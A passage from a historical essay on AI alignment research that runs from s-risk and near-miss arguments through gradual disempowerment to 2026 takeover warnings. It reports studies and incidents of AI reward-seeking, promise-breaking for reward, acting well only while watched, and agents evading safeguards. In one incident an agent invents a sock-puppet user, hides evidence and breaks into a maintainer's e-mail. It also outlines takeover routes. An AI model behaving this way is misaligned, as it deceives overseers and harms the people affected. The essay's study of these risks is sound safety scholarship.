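| Chance of managing each step | Success | Near miss | Indifferent AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% | −8 |
| 25% | about 6% | about 19% | 75% | −12.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | about 56% | about 19% | 25% | +37.5 |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% | +72 |

The expected value changes from negative to positive at *q* = 50%, where success and a near miss are equally likely. Below that point, the world would be better off on average if nobody had tried to align the AI. Raising *q* from 10% to 25% makes success about six times as likely but lowers the expected value. If the only outcomes were +100 and 0, the expected value would be 100*q*², which rises with every increase in *q*.

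However, more research starts to raise the expected value at *q* = 25%, well before that value becomes positive and while near misses are still becoming more common. Between 25% and 50%, people who looked only at near-miss risk would oppose research that improved the future on average.

The result depends heavily on how bad a near miss is, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If a near miss is *k* times as bad as success is good, the expected value is positive when *q* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is about 9% when *k* is 0.1 and about 91% when *k* is 10.

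Researchers can also work on near misses directly. At *q* = 50%, a safeguard that turned half of them into harmless failures would raise the expected value from 0 to 12.5. Ordinary research would have to raise *q* to about 60% to achieve the same gain. Tomasik likewise thought that research on avoiding near misses would probably do more good than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

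### Aiming to avoid the worst

Gloor credited the central idea of his 2016 paper to Tomasik. The Foundational Research Institute had first focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. Gloor came to think it mattered more which kinds of safety work to support. He proposed what he called fail-safe measures, which would limit suffering if control of an AI failed.

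Gloor suggested giving an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. He also suggested that researchers test early AIs on "dummy goals", which would be easy to program and would lead to a tolerable world if a test system unexpectedly became very powerful. He wanted safety researchers to start with the problems where failure would be worst, so that later progress would be less likely to end in a terrible near miss. He had no design for any of these measures, and he admitted it would be hard to make a backup goal take over at the right moment.

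Sotala and Gloor (2017) treated the subject more academically in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. To show that a future can be worse than extinction, they scored a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0. A future with more unhappy lives than happy ones therefore has a total below zero.

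A future can meet their definition of an s-risk without being bad overall. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million suffered terribly, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, roughly a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. But the other 99.9999% might be flourishing, which makes such a future hard to classify as either a complete success or a complete failure.

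A near miss can happen without a programming mistake. Sotala and Gloor report that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned human values from the historical record might give too much weight to values like these, and some people's enjoyment of cruelty might influence it too. Sotala and Gloor conclude that small changes to "a recipe for utopia" might lead to much more suffering than goals completely unlike ours.

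Sotala and Gloor accepted that human values might be complex and fragile, but drew a different conclusion from this than MIRI had in 2013. They argued that getting an AI's goals right might require a very large number of correct details, but that it seemed much easier to give an AI goals that merely kept it from creating a hellish future. So people who believed values were fragile did not necessarily ignore partial failure, and could even see fragility as a reason to plan for it.

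They thought that most discussion of existential risk had in practice narrowed to extinction. They did not reject Maxipok as Bostrom had written it, since his definition of existential catastrophe could include vast suffering. Bostrom had dismissed the policy of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, but they defended it, arguing that extinction is not the worst possible outcome.

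### Yudkowsky's principle of separation

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last updated in December 2017, Yudkowsky also treated some failures as worse than others. He called an AI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He held that designers should keep their AI far from any such AI in the space of possible designs.

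An AI that contains *V*, the exact formula for human values, breaks this principle because a single sign change makes it pursue −*V*. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI can also use the outcome that *V* ranks lowest as the most effective threat.

Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy, *W*, to the AI's formula, making it *V* + *W*. Under *W*, the worst possible event would be the creation of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If the formula's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But nobody would have a reason to produce the code unless *W* singled it out, so an AI able to rewrite itself would leave *W* out of its successor. A better decoy would be a trivial event that was going to happen anyway, with just enough weight that the AI spent a little effort preventing it.

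His preferred solution was never to give an early AI a full description of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every effect that its operators had not approved. If people trained it with examples, they would give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. The AI would then have no information about which fates are worse than death, so flipping the sign of its goal would not point it towards one.

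MIRI's 2013 priorities had included early work on indirect normativity, but Yudkowsky later recommended that the first powerful AIs not try to learn human values in general. He argued that any procedure with enough information to work out all of human values (*V*) also has enough to find the lowest point of *V*. He recommended this different design once he took outcomes worse than extinction into account.

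Yudkowsky did not extend the principle to extinction. He thought that any AI powerful enough to save the world would inevitably be close to one that could destroy it, so designers could only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He wrote that we accept this in calculators, where a design that answers 34 is very close to one that answers −34. He thought outcomes worse than death were a much smaller target that designers could hope to stay well away from.

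Two readers posted objections on Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One pointed out a real drawback, that such an AI would have no preference if it ever had to choose between extinction and something worse. The other doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since you find out whether someone values a cheeseburger by comparing eating it with not eating it. With Yudkowsky's labels, the AI could make all the ordinary comparisons and still treat death and torture as equally bad, which partly answers this second objection.

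### A flipped sign at OpenAI

A version of SignFlip has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers, including Amodei and Christiano, trained a language model to write text that people would rate more highly. A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty for straying from the original model's writing. The model learned to earn low ratings, but its text stayed fluent. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text.

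The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, someone asked whether this made a catastrophe of the same kind more likely than people had thought. One person replied that the chance was under one in a million for an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on a flipped goal, because it would probably fail to learn anything, and otherwise people would notice the problem early and switch it off. Persuaded by this argument, one worried commenter lowered a rough estimate from one in 3,000 to one in 30,000. In another comment, someone wrote that even a one-in-a-million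 risk was probably far too high for so terrible an outcome.

A calculation by Tomasik shows why such small numbers might matter. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. People who oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas SignFlip would produce all the suffering possible. If the chance of SignFlip is greater than one in a million, their values do more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik called this simplistic and did not adopt the conclusion. The probabilities on both sides are guesses, so the calculation is a weak basis for action.

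The bug shows that the mechanism is real, but easy to correct when the system is weak and somebody is watching. SignFlip is therefore most worrying if AI becomes powerful too suddenly for anyone to intervene. MisconfiguredMinds depends less on a sudden change, because makers might keep producing the new minds for years while people argued about whether those minds were suffering. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) predicted a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society would change together, rather than a sudden change.

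### Contested ethics and a missing agenda

How bad a near miss would be depends partly on ethics. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept a great deal of suffering if even more happiness could not be achieved without it. Sotala and Gloor also describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Someone who holds this view would in effect set *k* in the model above to infinity, so no chance of success below 100% would be high enough.

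*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, a forum post, argues that people's priorities differ because of their forecasts as well as their ethics. People who see a significant chance of terrible futures will concentrate on preventing those, and people who expect survival to lead to a moderately good future will concentrate on preventing extinction. The writer had found no strong arguments for any particular forecast and thought that people relied heavily on intuition. MacAskill and Assadi point out that there may be no limit to how bad an outcome can be, which raises the stakes, but they don't estimate how likely terrible futures are either.

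Another objection is that the work has no technical agenda of its own. In the discussion of the OpenAI bug, one participant called a flipped sign "just an ordinary bug" that an extra hour of reading the code could have caught. Sotala and Gloor's own recommendations begin with general alignment research. The objection is mostly right about SignFlip, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's principle, because designers cannot find out by debugging whether an early AI should learn the whole of human values. That is a separate technical question, though he only outlined an answer.

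### A small group

Very few people researched near misses or outcomes worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that there was "only little research" on s-risks, and most of the main authors knew one another. Tomasik thanked Gloor for past discussions, and Gloor thanked Tomasik and Sotala. Sotala had earlier worked for MIRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical future suffering and superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

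The Center on Long-Term Risk explicitly rejected the all-or-nothing picture. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) criticises discussions that focus on extinction and utopia, because survival need not lead to utopia and some futures without humans contain far more suffering than others. The group also chose different work, which is some evidence that the picture influenced what other researchers studied. But many of its members cared more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, which would have led them to s-risks whatever they thought of the picture. Yudkowsky's case better separates the effect of rejecting the picture from the effect of prioritising suffering, because his principle requires only the belief that some outcomes are worse than death.

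Even this group, which studied outcomes worse than extinction, paid little attention to middling ones, in which an AI might serve people tolerably well but waste half of what was possible. Tomasik did consider value drift, and compared a near-miss AI's values to human values with some random noise added. He thought drift among humans was less dangerous, because shared instincts would probably prevent the worst changes. But he noted that many Christians and Muslims have for centuries regarded eternal torture as just.

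The subject has since broadened. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into unintended effects of large projects, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and natural processes that nobody controls. People who work on s-risks mostly study technologies, institutions and values that could make them worse, and near misses are one concern among many. More recently, *The moral blind spot in AI governance* announced a paper on suffering caused by AI that people misuse or fail to align. The paper also warns that AI aligned with present values could make society's moral mistakes permanent. Gloor had already listed this danger in 2016 as "controlled AI gone bad", in which an AI has exactly the goals its builders wanted, but the goals themselves are bad.

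## Machine-learning safety research and gradual failure

Amodei and Steinhardt, who argued with Yudkowsky at the 2013 strategy meeting, helped to write a very different research agenda three years later. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that can cause accidents in machine learning. By an accident they meant any case in which a designer had a certain task in mind and the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated the problems with a robot that cleans an office:

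- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its job done.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
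- Distributional shift: habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a robot the wrong goal. Oversight is difficult when the goal is right but checking whether the robot meets it takes too many resources to do often. Exploration causes trouble while the robot is learning, and distributional shift causes trouble when it meets conditions its training didn't cover.

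The work on side effects shows how the agenda differed from MIRI's. Nobody can list every vase a robot might break, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on disturbing things. The simplest penalty is the distance between the room's current state and its initial state, but a robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better one compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps moving. They also considered limiting the robot's influence, measured in bits of information, but a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

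All these proposals use the present world as the baseline. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences", so a random change will probably make it worse. On this view, the harm an AI does depends on how far it moves the world from a tolerable starting point, so a small disturbance does only a little harm.

### Why they chose these problems

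Amodei and colleagues said that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with a badly specified goal. They thought people "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could study experimentally right away. They thought these problems were becoming more urgent because reinforcement learning was being used more, agents and their environments were growing more complex, and more systems were acting on the world without a person approving each step.

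Someone who believed in all-or-nothing outcomes could have agreed with every reason Amodei and colleagues gave, because none of those reasons implies that the future will be middling. Amodei and colleagues also expected the same problems to become more important as AI became more capable. Their jobs may also explain the choice, since four of the six worked at Google or OpenAI, where machine-learning experiments were the normal way to make progress.

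But the agenda does depend on the belief, which Yudkowsky rejected, that studying the faults of weak systems teaches people something about strong ones. In his 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, Steinhardt had already argued for working up from existing systems.

Critics later objected that the five problems put too much blame on technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the definitions with real cases, looking for difficulties that the framework doesn't cover. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by the stage of design where something went wrong. If a city bought a well-designed program for assessing benefit claims but gave claimants no way to appeal, that failure would not fit any of the five categories. Later accounts of gradual failure deal mostly with faults like this, which arise between AI systems and the institutions that use them.

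### Superintelligence without a single agent

Drexler (2019) gave one such account from Bostrom's own institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* noted that most studies of superintelligence imagine a single mind pursuing a goal, a model that began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. Drexler proposed treating AI as a growing set of services instead. One program translates, another designs circuits, and others do parts of AI research, so the whole collection can improve quickly without any program rewriting itself. General ability belongs to the collection, much as a city can provide almost any service although no single resident can. This resembles the distributed growth that Hanson had predicted in 2008.

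Drexler treated agents as one kind of product among many, which people may or may not choose to build. In his account, the dangers come mainly from what people do with powerful services and from the disruption those services cause. He therefore wanted research on how developers produce and combine AI systems, and on models that predict what people would approve of.

The main objection to Drexler's account is that buyers want agents. Checking each step of a long task is slow, so a company that lets an AI carry out the whole task may beat one that doesn't. AI companies have since sold agents that do this. Drexler allowed for such products, but their arrival makes his account less reassuring. He was closer to the truth about AI research, where people have handed the work to AI piece by piece.

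### Getting what you measure

Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 agenda, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. He thought catastrophe would probably not follow the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other kinds of failure, which he expected to occur together.

The first begins with a limit on trial and error. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but you can't quickly test whether you have helped him decide if Alice would create the society he wants. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure soon and often, but helps far less with other goals.

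Christiano expected people to use measurable substitutes for what they wanted, and expected these to work for a while. Companies' profits would at first reflect the value they delivered to customers, but eventually companies would make much of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in ever richer companies, but their advisers would trick them into thinking they had influence. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, machines would choose the measures by trial and error, and those machines would need a measurable goal too.

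In this story there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time. Reformers protest but don't know what to change, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. By the time civilisation spreads through space, current human values are only one force among many, and not a particularly strong one. This is value drift across a whole society, which MIRI had not studied in any of its publications from 2013 to 2016.

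In the second part of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well while people are watching. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be. They might be common, because many different goals lead a system to seek influence. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might get one that roughly does the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain from pretending.

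Once such systems existed, removing them would be hard, because rewarding the ones that seem nice would teach all of them to seem nice. Occasionally one would fail openly, as when an automated company took its customers' money and disappeared. Eventually society would depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a natural disaster might then start a chain of failures, in which each system that stopped cooperating pushed others into unfamiliar conditions. The failure could also happen quietly, with generals finding that the machines ignored their orders.

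This part of Christiano's account does contain a decisive event, but only after a long period in which people use, study and argue about the systems responsible. He later described another way people could lose control irreversibly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". After a while nobody could undo the change, because most of those doing anything in the world would be machines, and almost everyone, human or machine, would not want it undone.

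Christiano's essay implies a need for research on helping people with goals that are hard to measure, and on detecting systems that behave well only to gain influence. In a blog post that year, Hanson objected that economists' research on employers and their agents gives no reason to expect cleverer agents to make the problem much worse. People hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and usually lose only a little. This is a good objection as long as courts, rival firms and professional bodies remain under human control, but in Christiano's scenario AI gradually takes over those checks as well.

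Christiano also described the harm from failure as a matter of degree. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, adding that he had made the number up. An expected loss of 10% can mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything or the certainty of losing a tenth, so the figure is compatible with both all-or-nothing outcomes and partial losses.

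### Many owners and accumulating harm

A year later Andrew Critch, who had worked on MIRI's mathematics, and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They sorted problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. Most alignment research concerned one person and one AI. Critch and Krueger argued that solving this case would not be enough, because companies that each had an obedient AI might still compete in ways that pushed people out of the economy or left them too dependent to look after themselves. They called for research on groups of people who share control of an AI, and on groups of AIs that serve different people.

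One objection is that owners of obedient AIs could ask them for help in reaching agreements. This objection is strong if the owners want to agree and the AIs can make agreements that hold, but weaker when one owner gains by refusing, since an obedient AI would then help that owner refuse. Critch and Krueger were still mainly concerned with human extinction, so their account differed from earlier ones more in how the disaster would happen than in what it would be.

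In 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh explicitly distinguished decisive risks, which are abrupt catastrophes, from accumulative risks, in which less serious harms gradually weaken society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her main scenario, a "perfect storm" in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights combine until society collapses irreversibly.

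Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 10, and six separate problems each lower that limit by one. The society could have survived a financial crisis of size 5 before the six problems, but now it cannot. No one would have called any of the six an existential risk, and a historian who looked only for a decisive event would blame the financial crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way. Much of the remedy it proposes comes after deployment and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Kasirzadeh likewise wanted to study the connections among social systems, because examining one AI at a time would miss the danger.

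### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger, gave the most detailed mechanism for gradual failure. It offered two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.

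Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because the customer earns money by working too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national income, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work instead, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that got its tax revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens.

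Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual failure that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. Firms that keep humans in charge of every decision lose to firms that don't. Copying a trained AI is cheap, while training a person takes years and employing one brings taxes and safety rules. Workers who expect AI to replace them stop developing their skills, which makes replacement more likely. Losing human influence over the economy, politics or culture also weakens it in the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion.

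"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to buy food and energy. A simple calculation shows how the first could turn into the second. It assumes that the economy grows by 10% a year and that people begin with all the income.

| Yearly fall in people's share | Share of income after 50 years | Income compared with the start |
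|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 8% | 9 times as high |
| 9.1% | about 0.9% | about the same |
| 12% | about 0.2% | about one fifth |

In the first row, people would have lost most of their influence while becoming nine times richer, and they might well vote to let the process continue. In the last row, the same process would ruin them. The calculation leaves out increases in the price of land and energy, which AI systems might also need. Those increases could make people poor even as their incomes grew.

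The first row describes an intermediate world that the all-or-nothing picture leaves out. But Kulveit and colleagues think even this outcome would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends, and they describe permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They therefore describe a gradual route to a disaster that Bostrom's definition already covered. They reject the claim that change must be sudden more clearly than they reject the idea that there are only two kinds of outcome.

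"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes different research because it describes people losing influence gradually rather than in a sudden AI takeover. It calls for ways to estimate how disempowered people are, protect human influence and understand the behaviour of large numbers of interacting AIs. It argues that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough, and says that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of influence.

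Jedlička's main objection is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes forces that make things worse but none that counteract them. He thinks people would organise, protest and fight as AI changed their lives, and that their expectations would matter as much as the technology. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a society might likewise enter a crisis because people expect advanced AI, even before it exists. He calls such a crisis a "social singularity". The future could then branch, reverse or change suddenly.

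Jedlička is right that a forecast in which nobody seriously resists is hard to believe. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But people can resist a process and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues had asked why people would not notice the process and stop it, and answered that economic pressure would weaken the governments and habits they needed to resist. Jedlička shows that the outcome is less certain than the gradual accounts suggest, but this is more a reason to study conflicts over AI than to dismiss the danger.

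### Measuring one kind of misalignment

While these writers described whole societies, other researchers began to measure how misaligned a particular model is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model does what people intend or what it thinks will earn a high score from the grader, the process that scores its answers. In most training, the intended answer also scores best, so the two kinds of model behave identically and an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

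To test whether a model was seeking reward, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what it believed. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and reports in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each set had about 4,600 documents. If both copies wrote code in the style they had learned the grader preferred, the model was seeking reward.

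The researchers needed the authorities' preferences to conflict because, in their first attempts, a model that learned about only one authority's preference tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers tested the improved method on three models, each trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority each time on short programming tasks.

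They then examined saved copies from different stages of one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The most striking test had the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a programming task. In this test, OpenAI's leadership preferred whichever option the grader did not.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
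|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences between percentages can mislead near 0% and 100%, where there is little room left to move. For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues therefore used log-odds. If *p* and *q* are the rates under the two beliefs, the measure is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

Applied to the promises, this gives about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished therefore doubled the odds that the early copy would break its promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by nearly seventy.

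The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The fall to 9% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the copy's honesty depended on what it predicted would earn a reward. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on programming tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

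Højmark and colleagues measure a model's tendency to seek reward on a particular set of tasks. They reject the idea that reward-seeking is a "global binary trait", because a model may reason about graders when it writes code and hardly at all in conversation. Researchers can track this kind of partial misalignment over time and try to reduce it. The team's results come mostly from coding and from a model that had received no safety training, and they don't show how strong the tendency is in the products people use.

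The method also partly answers Yudkowsky's old objection that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of an AI's goals. Researchers can change a weak model's beliefs in a well-chosen way to reveal what it is pursuing before it becomes powerful. It is less certain that this works for very capable models, which may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found that models did recognise it when researchers stated the preferences openly in the instructions, which is one reason they used training documents instead. They also share some of Yudkowsky's fear, because a model that follows its grader has no reason to behave well once the grader is absent or powerless.

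### The incidents of 2026

By then, AI systems were causing problems outside laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate and had tried to evade safeguards and monitoring on a larger scale than the company first disclosed. In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

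In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports another case, which Christiano described in a lecture. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to support its request, hid evidence and broke into the maintainer's e-mail.

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that a series of gradually larger disasters would make him more optimistic. The 2026 incidents are the closest thing so far to the start of such a series. They were serious enough to alarm politicians, and they happened while people could still investigate and change the systems. Amodei and Steinhardt had correctly expected warnings of this sort.

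However, nobody can yet show that the disasters are growing. The incidents have no common measure of size, and the number that becomes public depends on what companies look for and choose to report. More agents were doing more work in 2026 than ever before, so incidents could become more common even if each agent became safer. Christiano also pointed out in 2019 that if people deal well with small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a failure they cannot survive.

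People also have to act on warnings. In 2013, Amodei assumed they would act on gradual trouble. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### A gradualist's warning

Christiano had long been the field's best-known critic of sudden-takeover stories. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three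 years.

He gave several figures that autumn, and they answer different questions:

| When | Period | Condition | Risk of takeover or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | One year | All things considered | nearer 10% than 1% |
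| 16 November | One year | Full speed, no precautions that slow it much | well above 10% |

The 50% estimate comes from *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and assumes that nobody slows down, so it does not show a rise from 15% in two months. The one-year estimates are easier to compare, and they suggest that Christiano became more worried. In his September statement, he had warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise or stable.

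His main reason was how quickly AI might improve. He thought AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research, and would then build systems that were even better at it. He wrote that within six months there could be more progress in algorithms than in the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. His other reason was that companies train agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He saw the recent incidents as evidence that this danger was no longer only theoretical.

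These views contradict Christiano's 2019 essay less than they seem to. He wrote in it that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature" of a sudden takeover. He could doubt that a sudden takeover was likely without thinking it impossible or expecting slow change to end well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

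He also accepted only part of the all-or-nothing picture. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would make the important decisions and people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he also considered the case in which people survived and lost control of their future. He didn't claim that avoiding a takeover would bring anything close to the best possible world.

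His advice also differed from MIRI's 2013 plan. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that weak security made it hard for companies to slow down, because somebody could steal a powerful model and race ahead with it. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he thought this would take at least some months and possibly a year. He expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

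People might not recognize even the rapid takeover he feared while it was happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against one another. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the AI was seizing power or the government was abusing its power.

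## MIRI's later position: survival as the dividing line

Long before Christiano's warning, Yudkowsky had adopted a more modest goal, at least for the first powerful AI. In 2004 he wanted that AI to work out what humanity would wish for and act on it, but from about 2015 he wanted it to do one very useful thing on request and leave almost everything else alone.

### An AI that paints one car

Yudkowsky called this a task-directed AI. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, the reference site where he explained many of his ideas, describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with limited effort. The alternative is a "Sovereign", Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. An AI running coherent extrapolated volition would be a Sovereign.

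A task-directed AI might be easier to build safely because it can ask its users what they mean and needs only enough power for the job. Its users also have less to explain. Telling a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but much easier than telling it everything people value. According to Arbital, limiting an AI to tasks might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

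The AI also has to stop once it has done a task well enough. Suppose someone asks it to paint a car pink, and after an hour it calculates a 99.9% probability that the car is pink. An AI that only has to reach 99% can stop there, but one designed to make the probability as high as possible has a reason to add another coat, then build better cameras, then take over the factory that makes the cameras. Yudkowsky called stopping at "good enough" mild optimisation, and Taylor's quantilizers were one attempt at it.

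Related problems were how to limit side effects and how to make an AI interpret concepts cautiously. An AI that has seen a few burritos, for instance, should define "burrito" narrowly enough that the next one it makes is certainly a burrito. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky also favoured restricting what the machine could do, so that safety would depend on not running a dangerous search rather than on getting the right answer from it. By March 2016 MIRI was becoming more interested in funding this work, according to *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016).

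This departed from MIRI's 2013 plan, under which an AI that got 70% of human values right would have been a failure. A task-directed AI might understand far less than that and still succeed, because it would not be deciding what the future should contain. Gaps in its understanding would be tolerable as long as it did little beyond the task.

Christiano doubted that the restriction added much safety. In the discussion below the Arbital page, he imagined a second machine that predicts what its users would order and usually acts on the prediction, consulting them only now and then. With good predictions, it would behave like the first machine and take up much less of people's time. If its predictions were slightly wrong, it would do things people didn't quite want for a while, but he thought even a crude model of people would include the fact that they don't want to die.

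Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was assuming the hard part had been solved. A machine that searches for plans people would approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that kills them. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious task-directed AI. They disagreed about partial misalignment. Christiano expected small errors in a machine's model of people to do little harm, while Yudkowsky expected a powerful search to find the cases where those errors do great harm.

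Another critic, writing on LessWrong, doubted the plan for the opposite reason. The critic argued that the modest task could be the harder one to specify, because what an agent wants may be a natural concept with a fairly simple mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate and change nothing important" may not be.

Arbital calls moral hazard the "obvious disadvantage" of a task-directed AI, because the people who give it orders face temptation for as long as they use it. The research problems listed on the page are all about the machine, so none of them deals with this hazard.

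### Stopping the other projects

An AI that safely paints cars doesn't help much if another company builds a lethal one six months later. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI's task to be a "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

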